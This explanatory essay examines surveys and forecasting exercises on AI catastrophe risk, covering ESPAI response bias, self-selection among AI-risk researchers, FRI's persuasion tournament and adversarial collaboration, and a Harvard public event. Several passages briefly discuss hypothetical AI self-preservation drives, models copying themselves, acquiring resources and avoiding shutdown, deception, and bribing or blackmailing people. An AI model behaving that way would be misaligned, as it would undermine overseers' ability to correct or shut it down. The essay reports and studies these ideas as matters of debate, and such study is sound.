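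There is less evidence on whether individuals give the same answer when asked again. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 of their respondents to the 2016 survey. The group's combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance in such a small group. The comparison also provides little evidence about individuals, because a group's average can stay steady when individual changes cancel out.

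ESPAI also can't show how many researchers would have said "don't know". Respondents could skip most questions, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, but they had to answer the one about long-run outcomes to continue. The NLP survey let people say that they were insufficiently informed or that a question was ill-posed, and fewer than 20% chose any such option on any question. That is some evidence that researchers think they have opinions on these subjects. It doesn't show that they have examined them, because people who enjoy politics also think they have opinions on imaginary bills.

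### Is the 5% a real estimate?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections to the 2023 result from AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that many were written from the perspective of people who fear existential risk, and that some asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually surpass people at everything. He doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism.

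Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the question on long-run outcomes, but not to the direct questions about extinction. Respondents didn't have to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist to answer those, and the median answers were no lower. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because a person who gives one number for the whole five-step argument may have considered every step or none of them.

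In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers many of the criticisms. She says the 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this kind. A review of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but its estimate for surveys that invite more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. She also thinks worried researchers are unlikely to have inflated the result, because the invitation didn't mention risk. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of such machines gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5%, as respondents overall.

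Of the researchers who answered any question, 95% reached the end of the survey, so at most 5% could have quit at the questions about extinction, as some critics suspected unconcerned researchers had. In the worst case Grace considers, the least worried 5% all dropped out and another 5% skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still a 5% chance.

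This rules out bias from dropout, but not from the 85% who never responded. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least 5%. About 49% of non-respondents would have to do the same for the median of everyone invited to be at least 5%. A modest difference between the two groups could therefore lower the median to 3%, or to the 2% that Zhang's team found. The median would be close to zero only if most non-respondents considered catastrophe practically impossible, and the evidence doesn't suggest that they differ that much from respondents.

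The team found that people who worked in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her own invitation, suspects that such surveys attract junior researchers. But heavily cited respondents were about as worried as the rest. Among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their current field, 48% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, so more experienced researchers may be slightly less concerned.

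The remaining dispute is about what people mean by 5%. Someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely may write a small whole number without meaning one chance in twenty. The best evidence for this comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses. They gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

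Grace replies that a person who believed the chance was one in a million would write 0% or 1%. It would also be strange if people who answered 5% meant almost nothing when so many others answered 10% or 50%. She adds that she knows of only one such result, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. AI researchers may also be more used to small probabilities than the average graduate. But nobody running ESPAI had tried the lightning example on them by 2023, so the similar medians across four similar wordings don't show that the answers would stay the same with that example.

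Both sides are partly right. The 5% is too rough to use in a calculation, and Grace herself says to treat the survey's forecasts as rough estimates. Many respondents probably had no figure in mind until the survey asked for one. But their answers weren't random, since anyone who thought the idea absurd could have written zero. Grace's main claim for the survey is the modest one that it refutes the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. The answers support that claim, because they show that a large share of the field was unwilling to rule catastrophe out, but they don't show that researchers had carefully considered the risk and concluded it was 5%.

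### How good were the forecasts?

Nobody can yet check the catastrophe estimates, but some of the other forecasts can be checked. The 2016 respondents did reasonably well early on. They expected AI to reach about four of the listed milestones by January 2022, and Zhang and colleagues count two that it reached. Some individual dates were far off. The respondents gave even odds that AI would beat professional game testers at all Atari games by late 2033, and it did so in 2020. They expected AI to win at the simpler game Angry Birds within about three years, but it still hadn't after more than five.

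The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares forecasts for 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected AI to achieve 15 of them later than the 2016 respondents had.

Zhang and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019, the date by which researchers gave AI even odds of proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals moved almost 12 years earlier. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier.

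In 2023 the combined ESPAI forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving the theorems within 22 years. Of the survey's 39 tasks, the one expected to take longest was solving a problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The forecast gave AI a 50% chance of doing that within 27 years, or by about 2050. But a forecast about the Putnam Competition had already moved by 29 years in only three years, so a solution could well come much earlier.

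The forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence also changed. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, but 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Researchers could be wrong about dates without overestimating or underestimating the risk of catastrophe, because their estimates of extremely bad outcomes assumed that machines would surpass people eventually, no matter when. Timing matters more for the 63% who in 2016 thought the alignment problem was less valuable to work on than other problems. If some of them thought so because they expected powerful AI to be far away, they had less time than they supposed, according to the field's later forecast.

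## Are people who study AI risk worried because of who chooses to study it?

**Self-selection** probably explains part of the worry among people who study AI risk, but nobody has measured how much. It is the distortion that arises when people choose to study a question because of what they already believe about it. People who worry about AI catastrophe often argue that the specialists who looked hardest at the question found the risk serious. If most AI researchers hold only a default attitude, outsiders should listen to the few who have examined the case. But those few may have examined it because they were already worried.

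Specialists in AI risk give higher estimates than other researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* summarises a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014. In that survey, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave AI about a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe such as human extinction, while technical AI researchers gave about 7%. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their question covered all causes, not only AI, but 25% is still far above the 5% that machine-learning researchers typically gave for AI in ESPAI.

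### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 already worry about AI catastrophe. The worried researchers have more reason to study the question, so 30% of them do, compared with 2% of the others.

| | Already worried | Not worried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Share who study the question | 30% | 2% | 4.8% |
| Number who study it | 30 | 18 | 48 |

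In this example, studying the risk changed nobody's mind. But 30 of the 48 people who study it are worried, or 62.5%, compared with only 10% of the whole field, so an outsider might conclude that studying the risk makes people take it seriously.

The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds of worry among those who study = odds of worry in the field × (share of the worried who study ÷ share of the others who study)

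The odds that someone in the field is worried are 1 to 9. Worried people are 15 times as likely to study the question, so the odds among those who study it are 15 to 9.

Persuasion could produce the same figures. If 48 researchers chosen at random had studied the question, about five would have been worried at the start. If study had then convinced 25 of the other 43, the group would also have ended with 30 worried members. A survey taken afterwards can't show which of the two happened.

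Self-selection can leave the people who study the risk more worried than the field as a whole, even when studying it only reassures people. Suppose study convinces 10 of the 30 worried people that the risk is negligible, and changes nobody else's mind. Twenty of the 48 are still worried, or about 42%, which is four times the share in the field.

Philosophy of religion is the usual comparison. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. Few atheists treat this as strong evidence that God exists, because they suspect that believers are keener to spend a career on the subject. Self-selection alone would explain the gap if theists were about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in it, the same ratio as in the example above. The philosopher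 Helen De Cruz later asked philosophers of religion about their histories, and concluded that upbringing and education had influenced their philosophical views.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because many philosophers of religion grew up with their faith, but hardly anyone grows up believing that misaligned machines will seize power. Some people get the idea from films, but others first worried because they had read part of the case and found it persuasive. They had already examined the question to some extent, and their decision to study it further doesn't make that examination worthless. Self-selection also doesn't answer any argument. An atheist who discounts the number of believers among philosophers of religion still has to say what is wrong with their reasoning.

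### Researchers who had thought about it more

ESPAI has some evidence on this, because respondents said how much they had thought about "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". AI Impacts lists the five options, which include "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this"), "a lot" (enough to have their own views) and "a great deal" (a particular interest in the subject). In 2023, 10.3% chose "a great deal".

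When Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction or similar disempowerment, the median probability was 9% among those who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought little or very little about them. The difference is modest, and we would expect it under either explanation. Grace and colleagues say of a related result that thinking more presumably improves people's predictions, but that people may also think more because they are concerned. The amount of thought people report is also a rough measure of whether they have examined the risk, because someone could have thought a lot about unemployment and never about whether people could control the machines.

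Some of the people whose answers produced the lower figure could not remember thinking about the subject, so by their own account their 5% is close to a default attitude.

When asked about long-run outcomes, however, both groups gave "extremely bad" outcomes the same median probability, 5%. Those who had thought more gave "extremely good" outcomes a higher median, 15% against 10%. If that difference is real, excitement as well as fear may draw people to the subject.

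Another table in the same preprint has a much more striking result, but it is not safe to use. In it, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little. If 71% of a group answer more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, but the table of medians puts it at 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict in a similar way.

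The table doesn't fit the survey's totals either. Its two percentages imply that about 1,000 people in those two groups gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 10% or more. Only about 1,020 of all 2,704 people who answered the question did so. That leaves about 20 such answers among the roughly 970 remaining respondents, or 2%, although the rate among people who had thought little was supposedly 34%. The 2025 journal version repeats both tables with the same figures. Unless Grace's team explains or corrects them, the comparison of 9% with 5% is the better one to cite, and the medians for long-run outcomes also need some caution.

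### Do the unconcerned know the arguments?

Severin Field measured knowledge of the subject more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field invited about 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included doctoral students, a few of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the fellowship that supported the study.

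Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the share who chose one of the two lowest ratings, meaning they had at most heard of the term.

| Term | Meaning | All | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI pursue what people intend | 33% | 30% |
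| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals lead to the same subgoals | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI do what a wiser, better informed humanity would want | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
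| Markov random fields | A way of modelling how neighbouring variables depend on each other | 41% | 44% |

At least 37% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, not 21% as the abstract states. The 21% includes only those who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, and another 16% knew a little. The true share is probably higher than 37%, since the lowest two ratings include people who had heard the term but knew nothing else about it.

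Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Empirical risk minimization is the textbook name for what machine-learning researchers do whenever they fit a model to data, yet 43% of the sample hardly knew the phrase. Some who didn't recognise "instrumental convergence" may likewise have thought about whether a machine would resist being switched off. 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

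People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40. In the paper's conclusion, Field nevertheless describes lack of familiarity as strongly correlated with lower concern.

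AI safety researchers may account for much of this correlation, although they made up only about 9% of the sample, or about ten people at most. When asked whether the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 3.27. They were also much more familiar with the terms, as one would expect of people who use them at work. The example of the 1,000 researchers also combines a small group that chose the subject with a large group that didn't. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would help show how much of it depends on them.

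The largest difference was between people who knew the term "scalable oversight" fairly well and those who didn't. Of those who did, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people knew the term that well, and some of them were safety researchers.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence fits that view, but it fits equally well with worry leading people to the research, because worried people look for books about their worry and learn the vocabulary there. Field tested only whether people knew the terms that worried people use. A fairer test would also check whether worried people know the best objections, such as François Chollet's reasons for thinking an intelligence explosion implausible.

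Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence because it randomly assigned what people read. Respondents rated nine statements, read one of four short passages, and then rated the statements again. Most of the statements came from objections that AI researchers had raised in Vael Gates's interviews, and were sorted with the help of Yampolskiy's classification. One passage was by Stuart Russell, on the alignment problem. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts very rapid progress in AI. The third was an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction or human-level AI.

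Readers liked Russell's passage best, but none of the passages changed opinions much. Concern rose slightly after reading, but the rise could have been chance. If the unconcerned just hadn't heard the argument, a clear summary from a respected researcher should have changed some of their minds. However, five minutes of reading is too little to count as study. Also, only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected a large effect but not a modest one.

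### Who stays, and which arguments survive

Selection also happens after people begin studying a question, because some of them quit. In the example, suppose that 12 of the 18 unworried people decide after a year that the subject isn't worth their time. Of the 36 people who remain, 30 are worried, or 83%. Someone who concludes that AI catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to keep working on it, so a survey of current AI safety researchers would miss many of the people who became less worried by studying it. Some do continue, such as David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who still publishes on the subject as a critic.

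Departures affect the arguments as well as the head count. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 10%, has complained that a small, intelligent community spent years building the case for concern while no community put the same effort into the case against. A fellow forecaster compared the result to Christian apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so the defenders have an answer to every common objection, and even a fair-minded reader may feel that they are winning. A neuroscientist or engineer who thinks the case for AI catastrophe is nonsense won't spend years perfecting a rebuttal, so the strongest case for doubt may not have been written.

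Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) give this complaint some support. They report that scepticism about existential risk from AI had received little rigorous treatment despite heavy media coverage. But the same forecaster pointed out that defenders of evolution also have better-prepared answers than creationists. More polished arguments are weak evidence for a view, and certainly not evidence against it.

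One reply to Sempere was that critics had put in plenty of effort, but mostly the kind needed to win an argument over lunch or write a newspaper column. The same commenter thought the imbalance mattered less as the debate aged, because the thousandth argument for a view adds much less than the tenth, and readers can inspect the important ones themselves. People worried about AI risk also look for flaws in their own case. Katja Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments, and that opinions at AI Impacts varied more than people thought. These replies are reasonable but incomplete, because each new kind of AI system raises questions that the older arguments didn't cover, and people with an interest in the answer will usually get to them first.

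Money is a less convincing explanation. A safety researcher's job does depend on other people believing in the risk, but defenders answer that anyone who wanted wealth or fame would have chosen almost any other career in AI. That is a good reply to the suggestion that people enter the field for gain. It is less effective for those who have already spent ten years in it, because they could lose their income, their reputation and many of their friends by deciding that the risk is small.

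Sempere puts more weight on social ties. He observed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people worried about AI risk live, often become more worried themselves. People away from their usual surroundings are more open to unusual beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true. His critics answered that social pressure elsewhere discourages worry, because AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction, and that people may need company to think about it seriously. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the alignment community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared the suspicion to what one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Both pressures are probably real, but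 nobody has measured which is stronger, and the answer may differ between Berkeley and a typical computer science department.

The most direct filter is the choice of whom to call an expert. In one forum discussion, a participant admitted paying attention mostly to people who had shown they could reason seriously about strange futures, and could hardly think of one who put the risk below about 10%. If taking the risk seriously is part of what makes someone look like a good reasoner, the experts will agree that the risk is serious whether or not it is. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* similarly complains that the community judges who should do this research partly by whether they have published arguments it agrees with, and adds that the arguments are mostly qualitative. In a field with regular measurements, bad results eventually discredit a group that selected its members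 for agreement. The case for AI catastrophe has fewer such checks, although experiments on real systems now provide some.

People also choose which danger to study, and this can lead them to overestimate the risk even if they are unbiased. Suppose ten possible threats each have a true probability of 1%, and an honest estimate of each is equally likely to come out at 0.3% or 3%. At least one will almost certainly come out at 3%. People who sensibly choose to work on the threat that looks largest will then have overestimated it threefold. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. Better estimates would later correct the mistake, so it matters most for dangers that nobody can measure well.

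### Changes of mind

Separating self-selection from persuasion requires knowing what people thought before they studied the question. The best design would be a deliberative poll of randomly chosen researchers, lasting weeks instead of a weekend. Debates in which forecasters and AI specialists were paid to examine the question together have come closer to this than Field's five-minute readings.

A cheaper method is to return to the respondents of the 2016 ESPAI, ask which of them have studied AI risk since, and count changes of mind in both directions, including among people who have left the subject. If studying the risk persuades people that it is serious, more of those who studied it should have become worried than stopped worrying, and the difference should be larger than among researchers who never looked into it. Zhang and colleagues made a small comparison with the 2016 answers, but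 it covered only timing.

Without such a count, the best-known evidence is that two of the field's most eminent members changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but that he no longer thought so. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital network can learn from different data and then share everything they learn, which brains can't do.

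Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. In 2023, after seeing what ChatGPT and its successor could do, he wrote that it might take only 5 to 20 years, and he began to work on safety. He already knew the argument for catastrophe, which he had debated with LeCun in 2019. He seems to have changed his mind about how urgent the problem was.

Simple self-selection doesn't explain these two cases. Neither man entered AI because he feared it, and both had a motive to resist concluding that their life's work might be dangerous. They also gave reasons that others can check. Their changes of mind are therefore better evidence than the opinions of two people who had always been worried.

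Hinton and Bengio are only two people, and they are not independent, because they have known each other and worked on the same ideas for decades. Journalists also report when a famous scientist becomes alarmed, but not when one considers the question and stays calm. LeCun had discussed the same arguments and remained unworried. The two men's reasons were mostly about capability, the first of the five steps. AI's rapid progress since then supports them on that step but not on the later ones.

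Some people who once worried about AI risk have stopped. One of them, who has a background in mathematics and computer science, wrote the post *three biases that made me believe in ai risk*. The writer already had skills that people admired and paid for, and felt that the only thing left to want was "cosmic significance", which work on existential risk seemed to offer. After restating the arguments without their special vocabulary, the writer no longer found any of them convincing. The post shows how self-selection can feel to someone it affects. As evidence about AI, it has the same weakness as Russell's talk of denial among his colleagues, because a flattering belief can still be true. The writer's test, restating the arguments in ordinary words, is more useful because anyone can repeat it.

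### Self-selection among doubters

The same process lowers the share of worried people among everyone else. In the example, once the 48 people who study AI risk move into a separate field, 952 researchers remain, and 70 of them are worried. The share has fallen from 10% to 7.4%, though nobody has changed their mind. Something similar may have happened among professional forecasters, whose doubts critics often quote against AI safety researchers, because a forecaster who became convinced of the danger might well have left to work on it.

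People also select themselves into AI. Most of them presumably think the technology will do more good than harm, and someone who expected disaster would be less likely to spend a career improving it. In Field's sample, the engineers and researchers in industry agreed most strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 out of 5, though there were fewer than 20 of them. They also have more money at stake than safety researchers do.

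Published critics are also a selected group. Few people write thousands of words against an idea unless it already annoys them, so people who write careful rebuttals were usually no more open-minded at the start than worried philosophers were. The engagement checklist's five questions apply equally to both groups because they concern what someone wrote, not why they wrote it.

Doubters can also leave themselves out of the evidence by declining to take surveys. When AI Impacts ran its 2024 survey, people who declined could follow a link to explain why. Only 12 did so, out of tens of thousands. Two of the 12 said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as attention shifting from present-day problems to long-term risks. On the other hand, a few people had written to AI Impacts to make sure that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. Twelve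 replies are far too few to show which tendency is larger.

The two camps may also differ in what kind of argument they tolerate. Field cites the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, from a philosophical one, which reasons about the limiting case of very advanced systems. In the discussion of *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one commenter suggests that many machine-learning researchers don't treat literal extinction as a serious possibility, because the case for it is harder to make to people with conservative standards of evidence. For many years, studying AI risk meant reading mostly philosophical arguments, so people who distrust such arguments would have stopped early and people who enjoy them would have continued, whatever they first thought about AI.

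## What happens when doubters and the concerned examine the arguments together?

Doubters and the concerned usually learn what the other side thinks and keep their own opinions. If people doubted AI catastrophe only because they hadn't examined the arguments, doing so should make many of them more worried. But in two long exercises that brought the groups together, neither side moved far. Newcomers do change their answers after hearing the case for concern, although the evidence for this comes mainly from a single evening.

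### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. The tournament had four stages and 172 questions. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes incentives for both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

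After four months of discussion, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a lesser disaster, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the specialists' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the discussion had not materially moved either side.

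Participants' accounts suggest that much of the discussion was thin. Damien Laird doubted that written comment threads could resolve such complex disagreements, and noticed fewer comments and messages as the months went by. Another participant thought only about a third of the group had joined in, and yet another remembered careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

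Each camp also found the other badly prepared. Peter McCluskey, who thought people were underestimating AI, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted being unprepared to argue with people who considered recent advances mere hype, having mostly forgotten that some smart people thought so. A doubter complained that most of the concerned had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with its better-informed critics. Both saw only part of the tournament, and FRI says that its specialists included well-published AI researchers. But if the two accounts are even roughly right, many participants never properly examined the case for AI catastrophe, and we can't tell from the tournament what would have happened if they had.

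### Eight weeks on one subject

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and only one subject. It organised an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

The 11 doubters were nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

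FRI paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median doubter spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. FRI asked the doubters to read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most doubters questioned experts on AI risk in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both tried to summarise the other's position.

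The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. The definition left out futures in which AI takes permanent control but most people survive, so it covered only part of what many people fear.

The doubters' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and its mean from 28.4% to 23.8%. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how politicians and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The arguments made during the project therefore account for only part of an already small convergence.

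Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The doubters and the concerned both listed instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be incautious as arguments for concern. The concerned correctly reported that the doubters thought extinction would need many things to go wrong and that killing everyone would be very hard.

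This resembles Caplan's ideological Turing test, but FRI's staff judged the summaries and knew who had written them. Understanding was also imperfect. Some doubters still wrote about the danger of "sentient" AI, although the second step of the five-step argument doesn't require feelings. One of them added that "independent agency" might be another name for sentience, so the difference may have been partly one of wording.

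FRI chose the participants because they disagreed. The doubters had already spent months in the tournament without becoming worried, and anyone whose estimate the arguments had raised above 1% could not have joined their group. The study therefore can't show how often doubters become worried when they examine the arguments, as a deliberative poll of randomly chosen researchers might. But it shows that capable people can study the case for many hours, describe it well and still think catastrophe very unlikely.

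### Questions that would change their minds

Participants also looked for **cruxes**, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them and an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event it described was and how likely catastrophe would be if that event happened.

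The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The forecasts of two participants, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, show how much the answer would help. Blake, a doubter, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

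If testers found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, and FRI combined these into a compromise figure of about 22%. The gap they should expect after learning the answer is then:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

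Answering the best question the project found would therefore close only about one percentage point of the gap, mainly because Yael would worry less if testers found nothing bad. The median doubter would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant.

Some of this is arithmetic, because a person who now believes the risk is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later believing it is 1%. Participants may also have missed better questions, and no event before 2030 can reveal everything about the decades up to 2100.

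Several popular talking points were not cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year, if AI wrote successful apps and review articles, or if the government required testing before release. Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence would not change it either. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce, and a doubter thought they would only stop people from trusting AI to act independently.

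Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, against 2% for the median doubter. But ten of the 22 thought such growth would suggest higher risk, eight thought it would suggest lower risk and four thought it irrelevant. Some expected an AI powerful enough to cause such growth to be dangerous, while others reasoned that if AI was making people so rich, they must have learned to control it.

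Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine doubters who answered that question wouldn't move at all. They would respond instead to other superforecasters changing their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, which is reasonable. Still, each group expected to recognise good evidence partly by who found it convincing, and the two groups looked to different people.

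These conditional forecasts are rough. One question was about two incidents by 2030 in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 37% after such incidents, higher than if they hadn't happened. In hour-long forecasts the figure was 17%, lower than if they hadn't happened, presumably because participants expected people to respond to the deaths.

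### Where the two groups agreed

The median doubter gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, compared with 88% among the concerned. Most doubters therefore accepted something close to the first step of the five-step argument, though they expected a long delay before AI surpassed people at everything that matters, including physical work.

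They disagreed more about the later steps. Doubters thought that AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which would require killing everyone, and that deception would take a lot of effort and be easy to detect. They also expected AI trained on human writing to pick up human values. The concerned replied that a system can imitate people in training without sharing their motives. They also appealed to instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals would give an AI reason to seek the same things, such as power and resources. They thought an AI wouldn't need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

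Part of the dispute was about whether AI could kill the last survivors. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity instead, the doubters' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The gap was still large, so disagreement about whether AI could reach survivors in remote villages explains only some of it.

The groups' answers were closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low average well-being, whether from AI accidents or from people misusing AI.

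| When the first such outcome happens | Doubters' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that time | 70% | 60% |

The medians come from different people, so they need not add up to 100%. The list is also so broad that similar totals can reflect different fears. But the doubters were not complacent about AI. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies.

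### What persuades people new to the arguments

The people in these projects were unusually experienced in forecasting or AI risk. Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a simpler test on machine-learning researchers in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). They showed introductory texts and talks to 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and asked how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one.

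The researchers preferred technical material written for people in their field. Their favourite was a series by Jacob Steinhardt that starts from how existing systems change as they grow. They liked Joseph Carlsmith's presentation of the argument about power-seeking least, although it sets out its premises more carefully than most. The sample was tiny, and ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind about catastrophe. Still, the result suggests that some researchers who turn away from the argument dislike the way it is presented. In Field's reading test, five minutes with a short passage changed little, which is another reason not to expect much from one text.

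A longer event at Harvard University, lasting about an hour, had more effect on its audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous survey answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people there gave before and after the event.

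The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. ESPAI's respondents had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023, but the Harvard version included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The audience was also unusual, because it had come to hear an argument that everyone will die.

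Most answers didn't change, but 29 people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 60% raised theirs and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard or read a great deal, 22% raised theirs and 3% lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

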